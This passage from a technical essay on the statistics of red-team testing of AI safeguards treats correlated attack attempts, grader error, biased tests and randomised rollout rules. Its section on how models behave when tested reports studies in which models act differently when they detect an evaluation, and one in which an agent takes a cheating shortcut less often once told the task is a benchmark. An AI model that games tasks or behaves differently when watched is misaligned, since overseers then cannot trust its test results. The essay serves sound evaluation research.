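All these calculations assume that each attack is a fresh draw. Red teams often run the same prompt many times, since a language model's answers vary, but a prompt that worked once is more likely to work again. Suppose testers try each prompt m times, for n attempts in total, and let r be the correlation between two attempts on one prompt. The variance of the success rate is then

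$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\{1+(m-1)\,r\}.$$

Suppose the 50 attacks on each side of the safeguard example were ten prompts tried five times each, with r = 0.4. The factor in braces would then be 2.6, so the 50 attempts would be equivalent to 19 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 8.1 points to 13.1. At κ = 4 the weight would fall from 0.68 to about 0.35, low enough that translation would get the safeguard.

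The effect can be much larger. In Anthropic's coding test for Claude Fable 5.1, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded without safeguards. If all 8,000 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.3 points. But nine scenarios had no successes at all, which would be practically impossible if every scenario had a rate of 9.26%. A beta-binomial model that matches both the overall rate and the number of scenarios without successes has an r of about 0.2 and a standard error of 2.1 points. By that estimate, the 8,000 attempts provide as much information about new scenarios as 190 independent attempts would.

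A count of zero is also less reassuring when prompts repeat. No attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts against the same model's browser safeguards. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 0.27%. But the attempts covered 110 scenarios, with ten attempts each, and if all ten always had the same result, the limit would be 2.7%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations from the mean within each group of related results. For Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.1 and 1.9 times the ordinary one on two other benchmarks. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes this adjustment, including for repeated answers to the same item.

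Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, confidence intervals based on these errors still contained the true value too rarely when data were scarce. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model with clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The clustered formula also gives a standard error of zero if no attack succeeds, because every result then equals the mean.

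Hariri and colleagues offer a formula for repeated trials that never gives a standard deviation of zero. For 14 prompts with 200 failed attempts each, it gives 0.13 points. That figure covers only the uncertainty about the average success rate on those 14 prompts. An attacker can use other prompts, so the developer also needs to include the uncertainty about prompts that nobody has tried.

Extra attempts on old prompts therefore soon stop helping. Miller considers the case where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. Compared with one attempt per prompt, two attempts cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. If writing a new prompt takes little more effort than repeating an old one, the developer should write new ones.

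### Errors shared between contexts

Running the same attacks with the safeguard on and off gives a more precise estimate of its effect, because variation in attack strength partly cancels in the difference. In the safeguard example, the standard error falls from 8.1 points to 5.2 in the best case, where every attack that beats the safeguard would also have succeeded without it.

Using the same attacks in every context has the opposite effect on the average. If the set happens to contain unusually many attacks that the safeguard stops, all eight estimates will be too high together. Suppose each estimate has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

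$$V = \frac{K\sigma^2+K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\left\{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right\}.$$

With eight contexts and a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the standard error of the average is 0.62σ, compared with 0.35σ for independent estimates. Averaging eight estimates with this correlation reduces noise only as much as averaging 2.6 independent ones. Adding more contexts can't bring the standard error below √ρ times σ, which is 0.55σ here.

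The covariance between one context's estimate and the average is also V, so the variance of the shrunken estimate becomes

$$s^2(w) = w^2\sigma^2+(1-w^2)V .$$

The developer puts this into the same regret bound and minimises the bound as before. Shrinkage now stops at κ = 0.752(1 − 1/K)(1 − ρ)σ. The table gives the results for the safeguard example, and all values except the correlation and the weight are in points.

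| Correlation | Standard error of the average | Weight at κ = 2 | Translation loses the safeguard above κ of | Summaries lose it above κ of | Shrinkage stops at κ of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 0.26 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.46 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.93 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

A developer who assumes independence therefore shrinks too much. At κ = 4, for example, the developer would add the safeguard to document summaries, but should leave it out if the correlation is 0.3.

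Correlation also makes the contexts look more alike than they are, because shared errors move all the estimates in the same direction. When the true benefits are equal, the sum of squared distances from the average, S, has an expected value of (K − 1)(1 − ρ)σ². In the example, S is 4.8σ². Independent errors would give 7σ² on average, and a correlation of 0.3 would give 4.9σ². The close agreement that led the James–Stein formula to pool completely could therefore come from shared errors, which are a reason to pool less.

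### Estimating the correlation

If the same attacks run in every context, the developer can estimate the correlation from individual results:

1. For each attack and context, record 1 if the safeguard stopped an attack that otherwise worked, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if the attack worked only with the safeguard on.
2. For each pair of contexts j and k, calculate the covariance of these scores over the attacks and divide by the number of attacks. Call the result $C_{jk}$, with $C_{kk}$ as the variance of context k's own estimate.
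3. Calculate the variance of each shrunken estimate as
$$s_k^2(w)=w^2C_{kk}+\frac{2w(1-w)}{K}\sum_j C_{kj}+\frac{(1-w)^2}{K^2}\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij},$$
and minimise the regret bound with it.

With 50 attacks, the correlation for any one pair is uncertain by about 0.14. It is safer to average the correlations across the 28 pairs and use that average for every pair than to rely on each one separately. If testers ran several attempts per prompt, they should average those first, so that each prompt counts once.

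Better still, the developer can avoid most of the problem by using the same attacks on both sides within each context, but different attacks in different contexts. This keeps the benefit of pairing without making errors correlated across contexts.

Errors from a shared red team are harder to measure. If one team tests all eight contexts, its skills affect every estimate, and the data can't separate that effect from the safeguard's real benefit. Giving each context its own team makes the errors independent, but differences between teams then look like differences between contexts. A better design has several teams each test every context. The developer can then calculate eight estimates per team and see how much they rise and fall together from team to team, although three or four teams give only a rough answer.

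A bias common to all contexts is worse, because shrinkage can't remove any of it. If every estimate is too high by B points, their average and any weighted mix of the two are also too high by B. If an automated grader misses one in five successful attacks and never raises a false alarm, a safeguard that really cuts attack success by 20 points appears to cut it by 16. Correcting for those misses in the example would raise the average net benefit from +6 to +10, and the net benefit for summaries from −2 to zero.

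The same grader makes an agent look safer than it is. It turns a true attack success rate of 3.6% into a measured 2.9%, just under the 3% limit for release, and running more attacks only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure. False alarms matter more when real successes are rare. A grader that wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes will report a success rate of about 1% for a model that resists every attack.

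To correct for this, people need to regrade a random sample of the transcripts, including attacks that the grader marked as failures. If the grader catches a share g of real successes and wrongly marks a share f of failures as successes, the real cut in attack success is the recorded cut divided by g − f. This holds only if the grader's error rates are the same with the safeguard on and off. A safeguard that changes how the model words its refusals could change those rates, so the sample should include transcripts from both conditions.

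## When tests do not represent deployment

Some gaps between tests and deployment are harder to correct than a grader's errors. Red-teamers may miss the attacks that real attackers use, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The trials then measure something other than the net benefit of deploying, and running more of them makes the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

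Economists call a mismatch between tests and deployment an identification problem. Manski separates it from statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows, and notes that only better data can reduce it. Under partial identification, even unlimited data of the same kind would narrow the truth only to a range. Stoye analyzes experiments of limited validity as cases of partial identification, including experiments whose participants are an unrepresentative part of the population.

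### One context with a biased test

Let μ be the net benefit that unlimited trials would show and θ the net benefit in deployment. The developer assumes that the two differ by at most b points. The estimate is normally distributed around μ with standard error σ.

Suppose μ is zero. The true benefit could then be +b or −b, and the test results would look the same in both cases. If a rule deploys with probability q, its regret is b(1 − q) in the first case and bq in the second. These add up to b, so the larger is at least b/2. No rule can guarantee a smaller regret, however many trials the developer runs.

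With few trials, noise keeps the maximum regret above this floor. Deploying on a positive estimate is still the best rule, and its maximum regret is σ η(b/σ), as for any biased estimate. Write a for b/σ and t for the worst true benefit in standard errors, which satisfies Φ(a − t) = t φ(a − t). The floor becomes the maximum when t equals a, which gives

$$\tfrac12 = a\,\varphi(0), \qquad a = \sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25 .$$

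Stoye's solution therefore changes at b = 1.25σ. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) explain in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that below this point the developer should follow the sign of the estimate. Above it, the smallest possible maximum regret is exactly b/2, and the developer has to randomise after some test results to achieve it.

In the safeguard example, the change occurs at about 10 points with 50 attacks on each side and at about 3 points with 500 attacks on each side. The next table shows the maximum regret, in points, when the tests can be wrong by up to 5 points.

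| Attacks on each side | Standard error | Unbiased tests | b = 5, follow the sign | b = 5, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The best rule's regret stops falling at about 5,190/b² attacks on each side, with b in points, or 208 attacks here. A developer who follows the sign of the estimate does worse with 5,000 attacks than with 50. Suppose the true benefit is +4 but the tests measure −1 on average. With 50 attacks, noise still makes the estimate positive 45% of the time, which leads the developer to the right choice by luck. With 5,000 attacks, that happens only 11% of the time.

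### Rules that randomise

Randomising restores some of this luck. Ishihara and Kitagawa describe rules that add artificial normal noise to the estimate before taking its sign. In the optimal version, the added noise brings the total standard deviation up to b/1.25. With 500 attacks and b = 5, the developer would add noise with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, which makes the estimate as noisy as one from 208 attacks. This is the same as deploying in a share of sessions equal to

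$$\Phi\!\left(\hat\theta/\tilde\sigma\right), \qquad \tilde\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{2b^2}{\pi}-\sigma^2} .$$

Montiel Olea and colleagues show that this rule is one of infinitely many with the same maximum regret. Another is linear. The developer never deploys if the estimate is below −ρ, always deploys if it is above ρ, and in between deploys in a share of sessions equal to $(\hat\theta+\rho)/(2\rho)$. The cutoff ρ is the positive solution of

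$$\rho = b\,\{1-2\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)\} .$$

Any fixed mixture of the two rules is also optimal. With 500 attacks and b = 5, ρ is 4.6 points. If the estimates were the same as with 50 attacks, the linear rule would put the safeguard in 72% of spreadsheet sessions and 7% of translation sessions, compared with 74% and 9% under the normal rule. The shares can differ more when the bias is larger. In an example that Montiel Olea and colleagues base on job-training data, b is almost five times the standard error, and the shares differ by up to about 10 percentage points.

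They recommend the linear rule because it randomises least, which they prove among symmetric rules that depend on the same weighted estimate and change most steeply around zero. The linear rule randomises only if the estimate is within b of zero, and not always then, whereas the normal rule randomises after every result. Discarding dominated rules, the usual way to rule out bad ones, doesn't help with this choice, because no rule is dominated when the sign of the true benefit can remain unknown. This includes even a rule that deploys only after bad results.

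The developer can also use the linear rule to find how large a bias it can ignore. For a given estimate, the breakdown point is the largest b at which the developer can still make an all-or-nothing decision.

| Estimate (points) | Breakdown point, 50 attacks on each side | Breakdown point, 500 attacks on each side |
|---|---|---|
| +16 | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| +8 | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| +2 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| −4 | 10.6 | 4.5 |

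A developer who thinks the tests could be wrong by 6 points would add the safeguard to all spreadsheet sessions after 50 attacks, but only to some of them if 500 attacks gave the same estimate. This seemingly perverse result comes from minimizing worst-case regret over repeated tests, not from any evidence against the safeguard in the larger test.

Refusing to randomise usually raises a developer's maximum regret only a little. Ishihara and Kitagawa calculate that the best all-or-nothing rule has a maximum regret at most about 5% above the optimum when b is twice the standard error, and 59% above it when b is ten times the standard error. The rule's maximum regret is always less than twice the optimum. Ordinary red-team exercises with a few hundred attacks are usually much closer to the first case.

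Biased tests are also a reason to shrink less, because averaging reduces noise, which helps less when much of the regret comes from bias. If the tests in all eight contexts can be wrong by b in the same direction, the largest bias of a shrunken estimate is b + (1 − w)κ. Putting this into Ishihara and Kurisu's regret bound with b = 5 and 50 attacks on each side raises the weight w at κ = 2 from 0.26 to about 0.88. Translation and document summaries would then lose the safeguard. The argument is weaker if the tests are too optimistic in some contexts and too pessimistic in others, because those errors partly cancel in the average.

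### Contexts with no trials

An untested context, such as the calendar tool, is an extreme case of the same problem, because all the developer's estimates come from other contexts. To do better than a coin toss, the developer has to assume a limit on how far the new context can differ from the tested ones. Ishihara and Kitagawa show that limiting its distance from just one tested context keeps regret finite. The developer can then choose weights for the tested contexts by minimising s·η(b/s) again, where b is now the largest bias of their weighted average.

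Suppose the developer believes that the calendar tool's net benefit differs from the email agent's by at most 2 points and from that of each of the other seven contexts by at most 8 points.

| Evidence used | Largest bias | Standard error | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent only | 2.0 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Average of all eight contexts | 7.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The average is much more precise, but relying on the email agent's estimate alone halves the maximum regret. In this case, giving any weight to the other seven contexts would raise the maximum regret. The email agent's estimate is +8, so the developer adds the safeguard to the calendar tool.

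Hierarchical models can perform poorly when tests do not represent deployment. Ishihara and Kitagawa, following Manski, point out that ordinary meta-analysis mainly describes the population of studies, while the planner needs to know about one particular target. In their simulations with 30 studies, the maximum regret of a hierarchical Bayesian rule was 3% higher than that of the best weighted average when effects could differ little between studies, but more than twice as high when effects could differ more.

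If the developer can test one more context, it should choose one that resembles the contexts it can't test. In *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that picking an experimental site uniformly at random was usually not close to optimal. When one site was the closest to every site that mattered, their method chose it almost every time.

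### What a partial rollout would mean

A developer could randomise by tossing one weighted coin for a whole context, or by giving the safeguard to a random share of its users. The expected regret is the same, but the coin can leave everyone with the wrong choice. Manski calls the second approach diversification. If the true benefit is known to lie between a negative number L and a positive number U, the minimax-regret choice is to give the safeguard to a share U/(U − L) of the population. For a test that measured exactly +2 with b = 5, the range is −3 to +7 and the share is 70%. The regret is then at most 2.1 points.

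A partial rollout can also supply better data. If the developer can detect successful attacks among real users, it can compare users who have the safeguard with users who don't, without relying on a test environment. This is a stronger reason for a partial rollout than the small reduction in maximum regret.

There are good reasons not to randomise, however. Montiel Olea and colleagues mention that randomising is inconvenient and that it is unfair to treat similar people differently. Ishihara and Kitagawa prefer all-or-nothing rules for the same reasons. A developer with a prior does not need to randomise either, because one of the two options will have an expected benefit at least as high as any mixture of them.

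The mathematics also assumes that protecting one user doesn't affect another, but an attacker who finds a safeguard in one session can start another session. If the developer assigns the safeguard by session, persistent attackers will concentrate on the unprotected half, and the developer will bear half of the safeguard's downsides while getting little protection from it. Assigning it by account and keeping the assignment fixed makes this harder, but attackers can open new accounts too.

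### How models behave when tested

How large b should be depends partly on whether models behave differently when tested. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, examined this using 20 tasks, each written in two versions. They introduced each version in three ways, as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, and as a standalone request. They collected seven responses to each prompt, or 840 per model. A second language model graded the responses without seeing the introductions.

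OLMo-3-Instruct, a small open model, gave harmful help in 3.6% of responses when told that it was being tested and 7.1% when told that it was serving a live user. The rate was not higher in the test condition on any task. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help 17.5 percentage points more often when told that it was being tested, and Mistral-Small and Phi-3.5-mini refused less often. A developer who assumed that tests always make models look safer would have corrected the results for these three models in the wrong direction.

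The study is a pilot, and its results are fragile. One task produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful responses. When Burnat and Davidson replaced the grader with a safety classifier from another company, OLMo's pattern remained, but most of the differences between models disappeared. The phrase "internal safety evaluation" also contains the word "safety", so models may have reacted to that word rather than to being tested.

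Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tried similar labels on 35 open models with 200 harmful prompts. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the unlabelled prompts, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. The rates for the two labels were one point apart, but both were about five or six points below the rate for unlabelled prompts, which a benchmark would normally use. Effects on individual models can be larger than these averages, and calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points.

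Evidence from real use is more relevant to b than evidence from labels. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar situations in production. The tasks were long, and in them an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models studied did worse in the evaluations than in production. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted results substantially, and a correct objective shifted them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

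Newer models may react more strongly to being told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment using a task that tempts agents to cheat. With one added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

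Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of all six models tested. But when *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed that kind of internal signal in two models, they did not show more self-preservation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The card estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, so the 43% can't be turned into a value for b.

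The same change in behaviour also matters more for some decisions than for others. When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, a 5-point error in the attack success rate causes a 5-point error in the net benefit. When the decision is whether to add a safeguard, the error cancels if it is the same with and without the safeguard. If being tested lowered both success rates in the running example by a tenth, from 30% to 27% without the safeguard and from 14% to 12.6% with it, the measured cut would fall from 16 points to 14.4, a bias of only 1.6 points.

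Developers can reduce b by making tests more like real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that hand-written and adversarial prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. OpenAI's *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment* instead replays past production conversations with a new model. Models showed signs of recognising an evaluation about as often in these replays as in production. In a study of GPT-5.4, reported in *predicting llm safety before release by simulating*, when the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts. However, replayed conversations contain only what past users and attackers did, so they provide little evidence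 about attacks that appear after release.

### Attackers who change context

Attackers can also respond to the developer's decisions. So far, each context's traffic share $p_k$ has been fixed at one eighth of all attacks. If the developer protects some contexts, attackers have a reason to move to the others, so the shares depend on the decisions $\delta_k$.

This case uses only coding and document summaries, and treats the example's success rates as the true ones. The safeguard cuts attack success from 36% to 16% in coding and from 24% to 16% in summaries. There are 100 attacks, and each success does $500 of damage. The safeguard costs $2,500 per context, which is the earlier $50 per attempted attack multiplied by 50 attacks. This cost comes from ordinary use, so it stays the same when attackers move between contexts.

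| Safeguard in | Total cost, attackers split evenly | Total cost, all attackers choose the weaker context |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $15,000 | $18,000 |
| Coding only | $12,500 | $14,500 |
| Summaries only | $15,500 | $20,500 |
| Both | $13,000 | $13,000 |

With fixed shares, the developer should protect only coding, because the net benefit in summaries is −2 points. But once coding is protected, summaries become the easier target. If every attacker moves there, 24% of attacks succeed instead of the expected 20%, and protecting both contexts would have been $1,500 cheaper, or 3 points per attack. The regret formula with fixed shares gives a loss of zero, because leaving summaries unprotected is the best choice under that assumption.

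The decision can change even if only some attackers move. If a share m moves and the rest stay evenly split, protecting only coding costs $12,500 + $2,000m, which exceeds $13,000 when m is above one quarter.

The developer also can no longer decide about each context separately. A safeguard in summaries stops nothing if coding is unprotected and all attackers are there, but it lowers the success rate of every attack from 24% to 16% if coding is protected. Ishihara and Kurisu's method relies on a sum of separate terms with fixed shares, so its regret bound no longer holds.

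A developer can get a cautious estimate of the loss by assuming that all attacks go to the context where they succeed most often. This will overstate the loss if attackers can't easily switch contexts or have little to gain in that one. A better forecast would weight the success rate in each context by what an attacker could gain there.
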